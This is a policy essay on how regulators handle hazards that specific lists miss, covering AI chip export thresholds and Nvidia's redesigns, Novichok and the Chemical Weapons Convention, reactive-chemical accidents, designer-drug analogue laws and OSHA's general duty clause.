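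Research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes is prohibited only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", which leaves a lot to judgment. Investigators must assess their own projects continuously. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of prohibited research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An independent board will review work that might meet the definition, and it may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project does not meet it. Anyone who fails to recognize and report prohibited research can lose federal funding for up to five years. In one respect this is harsher than the employers' general duty, which covers only recognized hazards.

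ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health preparedness agency, presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" in place of several subjective ones. Many scientists think it is less clear than what it replaced. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports the reaction of Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter oversight. Lipsitch expects the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, believes its purpose is to discourage infectious disease research in general. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that stopping such broad categories of work would weaken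 the response to future outbreaks.

Experience so far gives these critics some support. Funders paused 40 projects in 2025 under the executive order, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it set its own requirements. One section of the White House policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH adopted the shorter period, which ended in mid-November, but does not appear to have published the guidance by early December. A broad definition can cover a new organism as soon as it appears, but it can also hold up ordinary research for more than a year while officials work out what the definition means.

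The new research policy leaves in force the select agent rules, which apply to everyone in the country but cover only listed organisms. The policy itself covers any organism but relies on the threat of losing federal money, and according to its own text, stopping all such research would take legislation. A privately funded laboratory working with a dangerous unlisted organism could therefore fall outside both sets of controls. The new DNA screening policy also depends on federal funding for enforcement. One likely reason for this approach is that a government can attach a vague condition to a grant more easily than it can imprison someone for breaking a vague rule.

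NIH has proposed a similar change to its everyday biosafety rules. For nearly fifty years these have covered work with recombinant DNA, and later synthetic DNA, so research on an unmodified natural pathogen could fall outside them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biohazards while reducing the paperwork for low-risk work. The draft would cover "known or potential biohazards", including natural organisms that cause human disease, according to NIH's comparison of the current and draft rules (NIH, 2026). It would still bind only institutions that NIH supports.

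## How do export controls reach technology that no list names?

Most of the pathogens that worry governments have been known for decades, so a list can go years without revision and still include nearly all of them. Export controls apply to products such as computer chips, whose makers constantly release new models and can redesign one to fall just outside a rule. Export controls therefore show whether frequent amendments and catch-all controls can keep a list useful when technology changes quickly.

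### The list and its parameters

The main American list is the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. It covers "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technical know-how that also have military uses. Each entry has a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Each entry also gives a reason for control, which together with the destination determines whether an exporter needs a license.

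Many entries define items by measurable parameters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reprints two entries for rechargeable battery cells. One requires licenses for many countries if a cell stores more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram, while the other covers cells that store 350 or less and restricts sales to only a few countries. If no entry describes a product, companies can ship it to most of the world without a license.

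Many of the parameters come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that has coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods since 1996. It replaced COCOM, a Cold War body that closed in 1994. All members must agree before the common lists change, and each must then put the change into its own law.

Both steps can be slow. In December 2013 the members agreed to control tools for running "intrusion software", which secretly takes data from computers or alters how they work. Security researchers objected that the wording would also stop them from telling colleagues abroad about software flaws. Changing the wording took another unanimous decision, in 2017, and the American rule did not take effect until 2022.

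Members have found it harder to agree on additions since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because Russia is a member and can veto them. Other members have instead adopted national controls, often after talking to allies. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, and the United States added quantum computers to its own list in 2024.

The AI chip controls also began as a national measure. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to replace them with a multilateral version if one of the international groups adopted it. A year later the agency said it would submit them to Wassenaar, but in November 2026 it was still revising its own rules.

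### Controls that depend on the customer

A list of sensitive equipment will probably not include an ordinary pump, even though someone could install one in a nerve gas plant. American catch-all controls date from the early 1990s, when governments were learning how much unlisted Western equipment had gone into Iraq's weapons programs. Under these controls, an exporter needs a license for any item, listed or not, if the exporter knows that the buyer will use the item for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or for missiles. The Bureau of Industry and Security later added other uses, including military use in certain countries.

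"Knowledge" here includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer knowledge if an exporter deliberately avoided the facts. Exporters don't have to investigate every customer, but they must follow up warning signs, such as a buyer whose business has no obvious need for the product. BIS also keeps an Entity List of customers the government already distrusts, and for these an exporter mainly has to know who the parties to the sale are.

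Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation (Regulation 2021/821) covers unlisted items intended for, among other things, weapons of mass destruction or military use in countries under an arms embargo. An exporter who is aware of such a use must notify the national authority, which decides whether to require a license. Member states may also require a license when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

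BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter saying that certain exports need a license because of the risk of a prohibited use. The requirement applies even if the company suspected nothing. A letter can take effect immediately, but it binds only its recipients, and the public may not hear of it unless a recipient discloses it.

Since 2012 BIS has also had a temporary classification, 0Y521, for technology that no entry describes but that could give a significant military or intelligence advantage. The exporter only has to know whether its product fits the description. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can extend it to three while the government seeks agreement from other countries. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to analyze satellite and aerial images. An official has to notice the technology first, so 0Y521 is a faster way of adding to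 the list.

Catch-all controls that depend on what the seller knows work badly when customers can hide what they are doing. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for new controls on China, whose policy of "military-civil fusion" mixes civilian and military industry. A seller might not know where its chips would end up, but a performance threshold applies regardless of what the seller knows.

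### How Nvidia redesigned the A100

In August 2022 the government used an "is informed" letter to stop Nvidia from selling its A100 chip, and the newer H100, to China without a license. The rule of October 7 that year replaced this with general thresholds. It covered a chip only if it met two tests:

- The chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.
- Its processing score was 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

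Nvidia advertised 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the A100, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its link speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results.

By November 2022 Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score as the restricted A100 but a link speed of only 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 fell under a less strict entry on the control list, which mainly restricts sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea. When a rule covers only products that meet two thresholds, a manufacturer can avoid it by keeping a product below either one, and will presumably reduce whichever kind of performance its customers will miss least.

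Nvidia had not broken any rule. One commenter on the 2022 rule told the Bureau of Industry and Security that companies' sophisticated compliance programs should reduce the need for more controls. The bureau replied that such programs "are designed to follow the rules as they are written".

The agency concluded from press reports, public comments and intelligence that some chips below the 2022 thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as chips above them. It released new thresholds on October 17, 2023, about a year after the first set. In the meantime, sellers needed a license if they knew a chip was going into a Chinese supercomputer, and 28 Chinese organizations on the Entity List faced tighter controls. Neither measure did much to restrict ordinary sales to Chinese internet companies.

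The 2023 rule dropped the link speed test. A data center chip fell into the most restricted group if its score was 4,800 or more, or if its score was 1,600 or more and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density test, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. A lower tier covered data center chips with somewhat lower figures. Exporters could sell these to China if they notified BIS first and it raised no objection within 25 days.

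Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 threshold for one of the lower tier's tests, and its density was too low for the other. The H20 also had fast memory and fast links, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025, about eighteen months after the 2023 thresholds, the government told Nvidia by letter that the H20 needed a license too.

| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
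|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |

The scores and densities follow from Nvidia's published specifications. They fit Braithwaite's prediction that companies with a lot at stake will arrange their affairs to fall just outside a precise rule.

### The rules in late 2026

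The United States has loosened export controls as well as tightened them. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) revised the chip controls and added a control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control on weights initially applied to models that took 10^26 or more operations to train. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of it, including the control on weights.

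Chips above the 2023 thresholds still need a license for export to China. Until 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse such applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports from the United States of chips with a score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold. Exporters must show that the sales will not delay American orders. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its American sales, and an independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' capabilities.

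The newest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, covers remote access to restricted chips. A Chinese company could rent time on these chips in another country without importing any, a gap that better chip thresholds could not close. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from a Washington law firm, traces the gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

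A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that remote access could defeat the chip controls. BIS agreed in October 2023 that this was a concern and asked for ideas, but it took three more years to issue a rule. Meanwhile, the agency relied on controls over physical shipments, including sales to foreign branches of Chinese companies. In May 2025 it also warned that the older catch-all controls could apply if a seller knew that a data center would train models for weapons programs or military intelligence.

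The new rule combines a catch-all control with a threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, or roughly 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s. Data centers that already provide this much computing power have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on, though it exempts many sales to American companies in those countries.

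Operators may also try to stay under this threshold by dividing a customer's work among several sites. BIS anticipated this and counts linked data centers as one. The law firm advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites as one, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

Another recent measure puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A factory that makes advanced chips for a designer BIS has not approved must presume that they are restricted data center chips unless it can show otherwise. The November rule gives the factory fewer ways to show this.

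### The case for measurable proxies

The government is worried about what someone might do with a powerful AI system, but its rule uses one component's processing score as a proxy for that risk. The A800 and H20 show that a chip can fall outside the limits and still be useful for much of what the government wanted to prevent. A threshold can also cover harmless products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scored above 4,800, so BIS had to create an exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. That exception depends on a chip's purpose, which had mostly been irrelevant under the rule.

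Exporters still seem to prefer specific entries. The 2022 rule extended its license requirements to any item "elsewhere" on the control list that met the same performance levels. Companies objected that they could not tell how to classify their products, particularly those with encryption, and asked for specific entries. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the phrase with nine named entries.

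Numerical thresholds can still be unclear. The 2022 thresholds depended on counting "operations", but the rule did not define the word and chipmakers used it in different ways. The 2023 rule included a formula, which BIS worked out with its industry advisers.

A threshold is also fairly easy to enforce. An exporter calculates the score from the highest performance claimed in the manufacturer's manual or brochure, and a laboratory can check a sample of chips. Investigators enforcing a catch-all control may have to prove what a salesperson knew about an overseas customer. Neither approach catches a smuggler who lies on the customs form.

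The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also amend its thresholds quickly, because export control law exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. The January 2026 rule took effect on the day it was published, whereas the last review of the select agent list took nearly five years. When companies asked for longer notice of chip rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But acting quickly can lead to mistakes. The 2023 rules needed a further round of corrections, which BIS announced in *Commerce Releases Clarifications of Export Control Rules*.

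A product designed around a published threshold is usually easy to spot, while a customer who lies about an end use may go undetected for years. Nvidia sold the A800 openly, and anyone could compare its specifications with the rule. BIS still took about a year to cover the chip, so most of the delay probably came from deciding what to do and drafting the new thresholds.

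## What happens when a list is backed by a general prohibition?

In export control, most restrictions come from the list, and the catch-alls supplement it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, instead starts with a general ban and uses lists mainly to organize inspections. American law on industrial chemicals and the drug laws of several countries also combine lists with general provisions. Unlisted substances have killed people in each of these fields, so we can see what the general provisions contributed.

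### Novichok and the general purpose criterion

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical is a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in an amount that fits that purpose. Diplomats call this test the general purpose criterion. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to treat water, but filling a bomb with it is prohibited. A chemical intended as a weapon counts as one even if it appears on no list, according to a student guide from the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025).

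The Convention's three lists, called schedules, have a narrower purpose. They identify chemicals for "the application of verification measures", according to the treaty text reproduced by India's national authority, NACWC. Governments must declare certain activities with scheduled chemicals, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. A state that makes an unlisted nerve agent as a weapon still breaks the Convention, but routine inspections are much less likely to find it.

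Soviet chemists developed the nerve agents known as Novichoks during the Cold War. By the time the OPCW's scientific advisers considered the subject in 2011, possible chemical structures had been in print for years, including in a 2008 memoir by Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist from the Soviet program. The published structures contradicted one another, and the advisers had no data to verify any of them, so the schedules stayed as they were (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

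On March 4, 2018, someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. On June 30 the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died. The agent was not on any of the schedules. CBW Events, a chronicle of chemical and biological weapons, pointed out that the general ban still applied.

The general prohibition settled the legal question quickly. Nine days after the Salisbury attack, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia had very probably been involved in using a chemical weapon and had failed to declare its old weapons programs. An OPCW team took samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Russia denied the allegations. Britain did not invoke the Convention's formal clarification procedure, and the main penalties came from governments that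 expelled Russian diplomats on their own authority.

The first changes ever made to the schedules took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia proposed its own in November. The Council approved the three countries' proposal in January 2019 and rejected Russia's in February. It rejected Russia's largely because the OPCW's staff had concluded that one of its five parts did not meet the criteria for listing. Russia then objected to the approval and Burundi to the rejection, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states. The conference adopted the three countries' proposal and a revised version of Russia's on November 27, 2019.

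Adding the agents to the list had practical effects beyond the existing ban. Governments now had to declare permitted work with them, and the OPCW added test data to the database that laboratories use to identify samples. In 2018 the OPCW's scientific advisers had found no verifiable public information on how toxic the agents were, how to treat exposure or how to detect them. Earlier listing might therefore have helped doctors and investigators, even if it would not have stopped the attackers.

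In August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW tests found another unscheduled nerve agent, which combined structural features of several of the newly added chemicals. Nobody outside the operation knows whether the agent's makers had the new schedules in mind. Kelle took the case as a sign that lists have inherent limits as a way to implement a general ban, and recommended that governments reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

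### Reactive chemicals

In 1984 a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. American regulators responded with two rules, each with its own list of chemicals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued its process safety rule in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its risk management rule in 1996 to protect the public. A plant that holds more than a set amount of a listed chemical must analyze what could go wrong, train its staff and plan for emergencies.

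Section 112(r)(1) of the Clean Air Act imposes a general duty on any facility with "extremely hazardous substances". Since November 1990, these facilities have had to identify the hazards of an accidental release, design and maintain a safe plant, and limit the consequences if a release occurs. The statute does not define those substances. EPA's *Which chemicals are covered by the general duty provisions?* explains that they are not limited to the agency's lists, and cites a Senate report that describes an intent to include agents that "may or may not be listed". EPA warns that a company remains under the general duty even if it reduces its stock below the risk management threshold, because the duty applies to any amount.

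Lists are a poor fit for reactive hazards, which arise when chemicals decompose or react out of control, because the danger depends on temperature, quantity, contamination and what other chemicals are present. In 1999 a truck driver brought sodium hydrosulfide to a Michigan leather plant. The shift supervisor mistook it for another chemical and told the driver to unload it into a tank of ferrous sulfate. Neither chemical was on OSHA's list, but together they gave off hydrogen sulfide gas, which killed the driver.

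In *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot regulate, examined how common such cases were. Its staff searched more than 40 databases, journals and other sources for serious accidents between January 1980 and June 2001 caused mainly by an uncontrolled reaction. They left out transport, laboratories, mining, explosives manufacture and ordinary fires. They also surveyed companies, visited plants and held a public hearing.

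They found 167 incidents, 48 of which killed a total of 108 people. More than half involved chemicals that neither agency's process safety rules covered:

| Rule | Chemicals covered | Chemicals not covered | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| EPA risk management | 20% | 60% | 20% |

These figures are better evidence of gaps in the lists than of the effect of listing. Many of the accidents happened before either rule existed, and the CSB checked them against the later lists. It could not tell whether a plant had held enough of a chemical for the rule to apply. It also warned that its sample was too incomplete to show rates or trends.

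The gaps arose because the only reactive chemicals OSHA listed were those that a 1975 fire protection standard rated 3 or 4 for instability, on a scale of 0 to 4. The ratings were meant to help emergency crews and mostly did not cover what happens when chemicals mix. Only 10 percent of the 167 incidents involved a chemical rated 3 or 4. EPA listed no chemicals for reactivity because it could not find a technically sound criterion.

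More than 90 percent of the incidents involved hazards already described in published literature. A general duty ought to work well in such cases, since a competent company could have looked the danger up. Yet the CSB reported that EPA had only once used its power to issue orders under the general duty for a reactive hazard. OSHA, which enforces the employers' general duty, knew of no industry consensus standard on managing reactive hazards that could support a citation. An inspector could call a plant dangerous but had little to cite as proof of what a careful company would have done.

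EPA has used its general duty more readily against refrigeration plants that hold too little ammonia to fall under the risk management rule. Inspectors can compare these plants with the refrigeration industry's detailed written standards. A general duty may therefore be easiest to enforce where specific rules already exist, even voluntary ones.

EPA's emergency powers also depend partly on its list. EPA's *General Duty Clause Enforcement Process and Authorities* describes orders for imminent danger from a "regulated substance", while penalties and court injunctions are available for general duty violations more broadly. Companies can have difficulty knowing when the duty applies. In *Enforcement Trends Under The Clean Air Act's General Duty Clause*, Ware (2020) warned that many facilities could have obligations under the clause without knowing it, because EPA sets no minimum quantity.

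The CSB asked both agencies to cover dangerous combinations and conditions as well as individual chemicals. Labor unions had already petitioned OSHA for an emergency revision after an explosion killed five workers at a New Jersey plant in 1995. Two trade associations replied that a broader rule would be very costly, especially for small businesses, and achieve little. OSHA dropped the subject from its agenda in December 2001 and later gave no date for a decision, which left the board "disappointed", according to ISHN's *Chemical Safety Board irate at OSHA*. New Jersey extended its own accident prevention rules to reactive chemicals and mixtures in 2003, so the technical problem of regulating combinations could be solved at least in part.

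### West, Texas, and the rules in 2026

Ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer that can explode, was among the chemicals OSHA considered adding to its list in the late 1990s. A cargo of it had exploded at Texas City in 1947, killing nearly 600 people. Safety News Alert's *Multiple failures including by regulators led to explosion that claimed 15 lives* reports that the CSB found OSHA had left it off the original list by mistake, although its reactivity should have qualified it.

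On April 17, 2013, a fire at a fertilizer company in West, Texas, detonated the ammonium nitrate stored there. The explosion killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, and injured more than 260, according to the CSB's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The company also stored ammonia, which was on EPA's list. The CSB's preliminary investigation found that the company had considered only an ammonia leak when it analyzed how an accident could affect the neighborhood.

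The ammonia tanks survived the explosion. Texas Farm Bureau's *Federal report released on West Fertilizer explosion* reports the CSB's finding that employees and responders were more aware of the ammonia hazard than of the fertilizer hazard. The list may have influenced what people at the site worried about, although ammonia is also easier to notice because it often leaks and has an unmistakable smell. EPA's general duty covered hazards that were not on its list, but it did not lead anyone to correct the storage conditions in time.

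In January 2016 the CSB recommended that EPA add fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate to its risk management rule, and that OSHA either add the chemical to the process safety rule or strengthen an older explosives standard. CSB's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* also called for existing sites to replace wooden storage bins, which can burn and contaminate the fertilizer. Federal fire investigators later concluded that somebody had set the fire, but safer storage could have kept it from causing an explosion.

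EPA left ammonium nitrate out of its January 2017 rule and said it planned no immediate action. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) therefore closed its recommendation on the chemical, judging EPA's response unacceptable, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2019). CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2023) records that EPA changed its position in February 2023 and promised to consider listing the chemical in a future action. Safety advocates were still asking EPA to list it after the agency's next rule, in 2024, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *A new EPA rule is meant to prevent chemical disasters*.

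Meanwhile, successive administrations kept rewriting the duties of plants already covered. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of the 2017 requirements never took effect, a 2019 rule rescinded or weakened some of them, and a 2024 rule restored many. In February 2026 the agency proposed cutting them back again, with estimated savings of about $240 million a year. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would leave the general duty unchanged and does not propose adding ammonium nitrate to the list. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane, in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), expected a final version by the end of the year.

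A near miss in California showed that the gap extends beyond fertilizer. In May 2026, a damaged tank of methyl methacrylate, a chemical used to make plastics, overheated at an aerospace plant in Garden Grove. Officials ordered about 50,000 people to evacuate. Four days after the first order, the fire authority announced that the danger had passed, according to the state health department's *Information on Methyl Methacrylate (MMA)* (2026). CalMatters (2026) found that California's toughest accident prevention rules did not cover the chemical.

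The industry had long known about this kind of runaway reaction. Nearly 15 percent of the accidents in the CSB's old data involved rapid polymerization, in which small molecules join into long chains and release heat, according to Chemical Processing's *Chemical Industry Faces Scrutiny After GKN Thermal Runaway Incident* (2026).

### Drugs that chemists redesign

Some drug makers read the lists of controlled drugs and change their products to avoid them. Under the US Controlled Substances Act of 1970, officials normally add drugs to the lists, called schedules, one at a time after a scientific and legal review. By the early 1980s, underground chemists were selling altered versions of fentanyl, a powerful opioid, that were not on any schedule. In 1984 Congress allowed officials to add drugs on an emergency basis, and in 1986 it passed the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act.

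The 1986 act treats an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance, the most restricted kind, if it is an "analogue" of a drug in Schedule I or II and the seller intends people to consume it. Most courts require prosecutors to prove that the drug's chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of the listed drug. These courts also require proof that its effect is similar or stronger, or that the defendant claimed or intended it to be. Some sellers responded by labeling their products "bath salts" or "not for human consumption".

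Chemists have no agreed measure of substantial similarity. Molecules that differ by one atom may act differently, and molecules with quite different structures may act alike. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado considered a stimulant called alpha-ethyltryptamine. The government's own chemists had disagreed about whether it resembled a listed drug, and the judge held that the act was too vague to apply to it. The government then added the drug to the list. Other courts have mostly upheld the act, but one jury's verdict that a drug is an analogue does not bind the next jury, so prosecutors may have to prove the chemistry again in every trial.

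In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court also required prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the substance was illegal or knew the features that made it an analogue. This protects people who sell a chemical in good faith, but the distributors most likely to escape conviction may be those who never asked what they were selling.

Britain adopted a broader ban in its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which prohibits supplying any substance that affects a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicines and drugs that other laws already control. Prosecutors do not have to show that a substance is chemically similar to a banned drug. Simple possession is an offense only in prisons and similar institutions.

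The broader wording also caused disputes. The government's drug advisers concluded that "poppers", inhaled chemicals that relax blood vessels, fell outside the act because they affect the brain only indirectly. In 2017 two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed because the act exempts medicines and the gas is also used as one. The Court of Appeal ruled that year that the exemption did not cover canisters sold for recreation. In November 2023 the government also listed nitrous oxide under the older drug law, which made possession for recreational use a crime.

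A 2018 Home Office review found that the act had largely ended open sale of the drugs. More than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling them, and use had fallen among young adults. But street dealers took over much of the trade, and use remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The review could not separate the act's effect on overall use from other changes, although the end of most shop sales is hard to explain otherwise.

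The United States later chose something between a list and a general ban. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily listed all "fentanyl-related substances", which it defined by five kinds of change to fentanyl's structure. Congress made the listing permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act of July 2025. A chemist can check whether a molecule fits the definition, and nobody has to prove that it is substantially similar to a listed drug. The definition can also cover compounds with little or no effect, and some scientists feared that it would impede the search for overdose treatments. The 2025 act eased some registration requirements for researchers.

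In 2021 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that police had encountered far fewer new fentanyl variants since the class-wide listing. China also banned the whole class in 2019, so the American rule may explain only part of the decline. Deaths from synthetic opioids more than doubled between 2018 and 2022, mostly because of ordinary fentanyl, which had been on the list for decades. Dealers also began selling nitazenes, opioids that the class definition does not cover because their basic structure is different.

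### Did anyone enforce the general part?

The general clauses mostly provided authority after something had gone wrong. Britain's drug ban is the clearest exception:

| Hazard | How it came to notice | Time until a specific rule | General protection in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents | Published reports, then the 2018 attack | 27 months after the attack | Ban on all chemical weapons |
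| Ammonium nitrate in West | Earlier disasters, then the 2013 explosion | Still absent from EPA's list after 13 years | EPA's general duty |
| Fentanyl variants | Overdoses and police seizures | Case by case from the 1980s, whole class in 2018 | Analogue Act from 1986 |
| Nitrous oxide in Britain | Widespread recreational use | About seven years after the 2016 act | Ban on supplying psychoactive substances |

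British police could act before anyone was hurt because the shops sold the drugs openly and the legal test was fairly simple. OPCW inspectors had no comparable way to find a secret nerve agent. EPA inspectors could have visited West, but the general duty did not require the company to report its ammonium nitrate to them, and thousands of other sites held dangerous chemicals.

Novichok and nitrous oxide fit Kaplow's theory reasonably well, since specific rules followed the early cases. Ammonium nitrate does not, because it remained unlisted even though it was dangerous, common and well understood long before 2013. The cost of writing a rule does not seem to explain the delay well, since EPA repeatedly revised its risk management program. The general duty may have made listing ammonium nitrate seem less urgent, but industry opposition and changes of administration explain at least as much of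 the delay.

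## How does the OSHA general duty clause reach hazards without a standard?

OSHA uses the general duty clause, which covers only "recognized hazards", when no specific standard applies. Congress placed this duty on all employers in 1970 and modeled the wording of its 1990 general duty for chemical plants on it. OSHA has enforced its clause for more than half a century, much longer than EPA has enforced the 1990 duty.

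The bills before Congress in 1969 had no general duty clause. Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* credits its addition partly to Howard Pyle, then president of the National Safety Council, who complained about the omission to committees in both houses.

### What OSHA has to prove

An inspector who thinks a workplace is dangerous can't penalize the employer on that ground alone. If the employer contests the citation, OSHA has to prove four things:

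1. The employer exposed its employees to a hazard.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing death or serious physical harm, or was likely to.
4. A feasible measure would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it.

An independent body, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, hears these disputes, and the losing side can appeal to a federal court.

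To prove that a hazard was recognized, OSHA can use a company's injury logs, near-miss reports, internal memos or safety rules. Even if the company did not know of the hazard, OSHA can point to an industry standard or trade association guidance that describes it, or argue that any reasonable person would have seen it.

The fourth element has caused OSHA the most trouble because of *National Realty & Construction Co. v. OSHRC* (1973). A foreman was riding on the running board of a front-end loader when it went off a ramp. He jumped off, but the loader toppled and crushed him. Everyone agreed that riding on loaders was dangerous, and the company had a policy against it. OSHA argued that the company had not enforced the policy well enough.

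The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. thought this was quite possibly true but still ruled for the company. It read the clause as covering only preventable hazards, since no employer can rule out every reckless act. OSHA therefore had to name the specific steps the company should have taken and show that they were feasible and likely to help. The court could think of some, such as better training or closer supervision, but OSHA had presented no evidence about them at the hearing.

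After *National Realty*, OSHA in effect has to write a small safety rule for each workplace and defend it in litigation. Under Britain's general duties of 1974, by contrast, an accused employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Cost also limits the remedies OSHA can require. Richard Fairfax, a former head of enforcement at OSHA, told Safety+Health that the agency could not make a business with a $50,000 annual profit install a $500,000 remedy.

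Partly for these reasons, OSHA seldom relies on the clause. In fiscal year 2018 it issued around 900 general duty citations, about 1.5 percent of nearly 62,000 violations. A single standard on fall protection accounted for 11.6 percent. The low share doesn't prove that the clause has little effect, because most dangerous workplaces have familiar hazards that a standard already covers. Enforcement has also varied a lot with politics. OSHA issued 3,816 general duty citations in 1979, under President Carter, and 533 in 1982, under President Reagan, although Congress had not changed the clause.

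### Exposure limits from around 1970

OSHA also has one of the longest hazard lists in American safety law. Its permissible exposure limits cap the concentration of particular substances in workplace air, usually as an average over an eight-hour shift. Congress gave the new agency two years to adopt existing federal and industry standards without the usual hearings, and in 1971 OSHA adopted limits for roughly 400 substances this way. Most came from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968.

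OSHA expected to improve on these limits, and one of its early attempts was for benzene, which causes leukemia. In 1978 it cut the benzene limit from 10 parts per million to 1. Nobody had established a safe level for carcinogens, so the agency's policy was to set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. The Supreme Court struck the new limit down in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, concluded that OSHA first had to show that the existing limit left workers at significant risk and that a lower one would reduce that risk. OSHA did the analysis and issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, nine years after its first attempt.

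In 1989 OSHA tried to update the list with a single rule covering 428 substances. The rule lowered 212 limits and added 164 new ones. Industry groups sued because they thought some limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought others were too lax. A federal appeals court in Atlanta threw out the whole rule in 1992. It held that OSHA had to show significant risk and feasibility for each substance separately.

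Most of OSHA's 1971 exposure limits still apply. For example, employers may legally expose workers to 500 parts per million of n-hexane, a solvent that damages nerves. The government's own occupational health researchers recommend a limit of 50.

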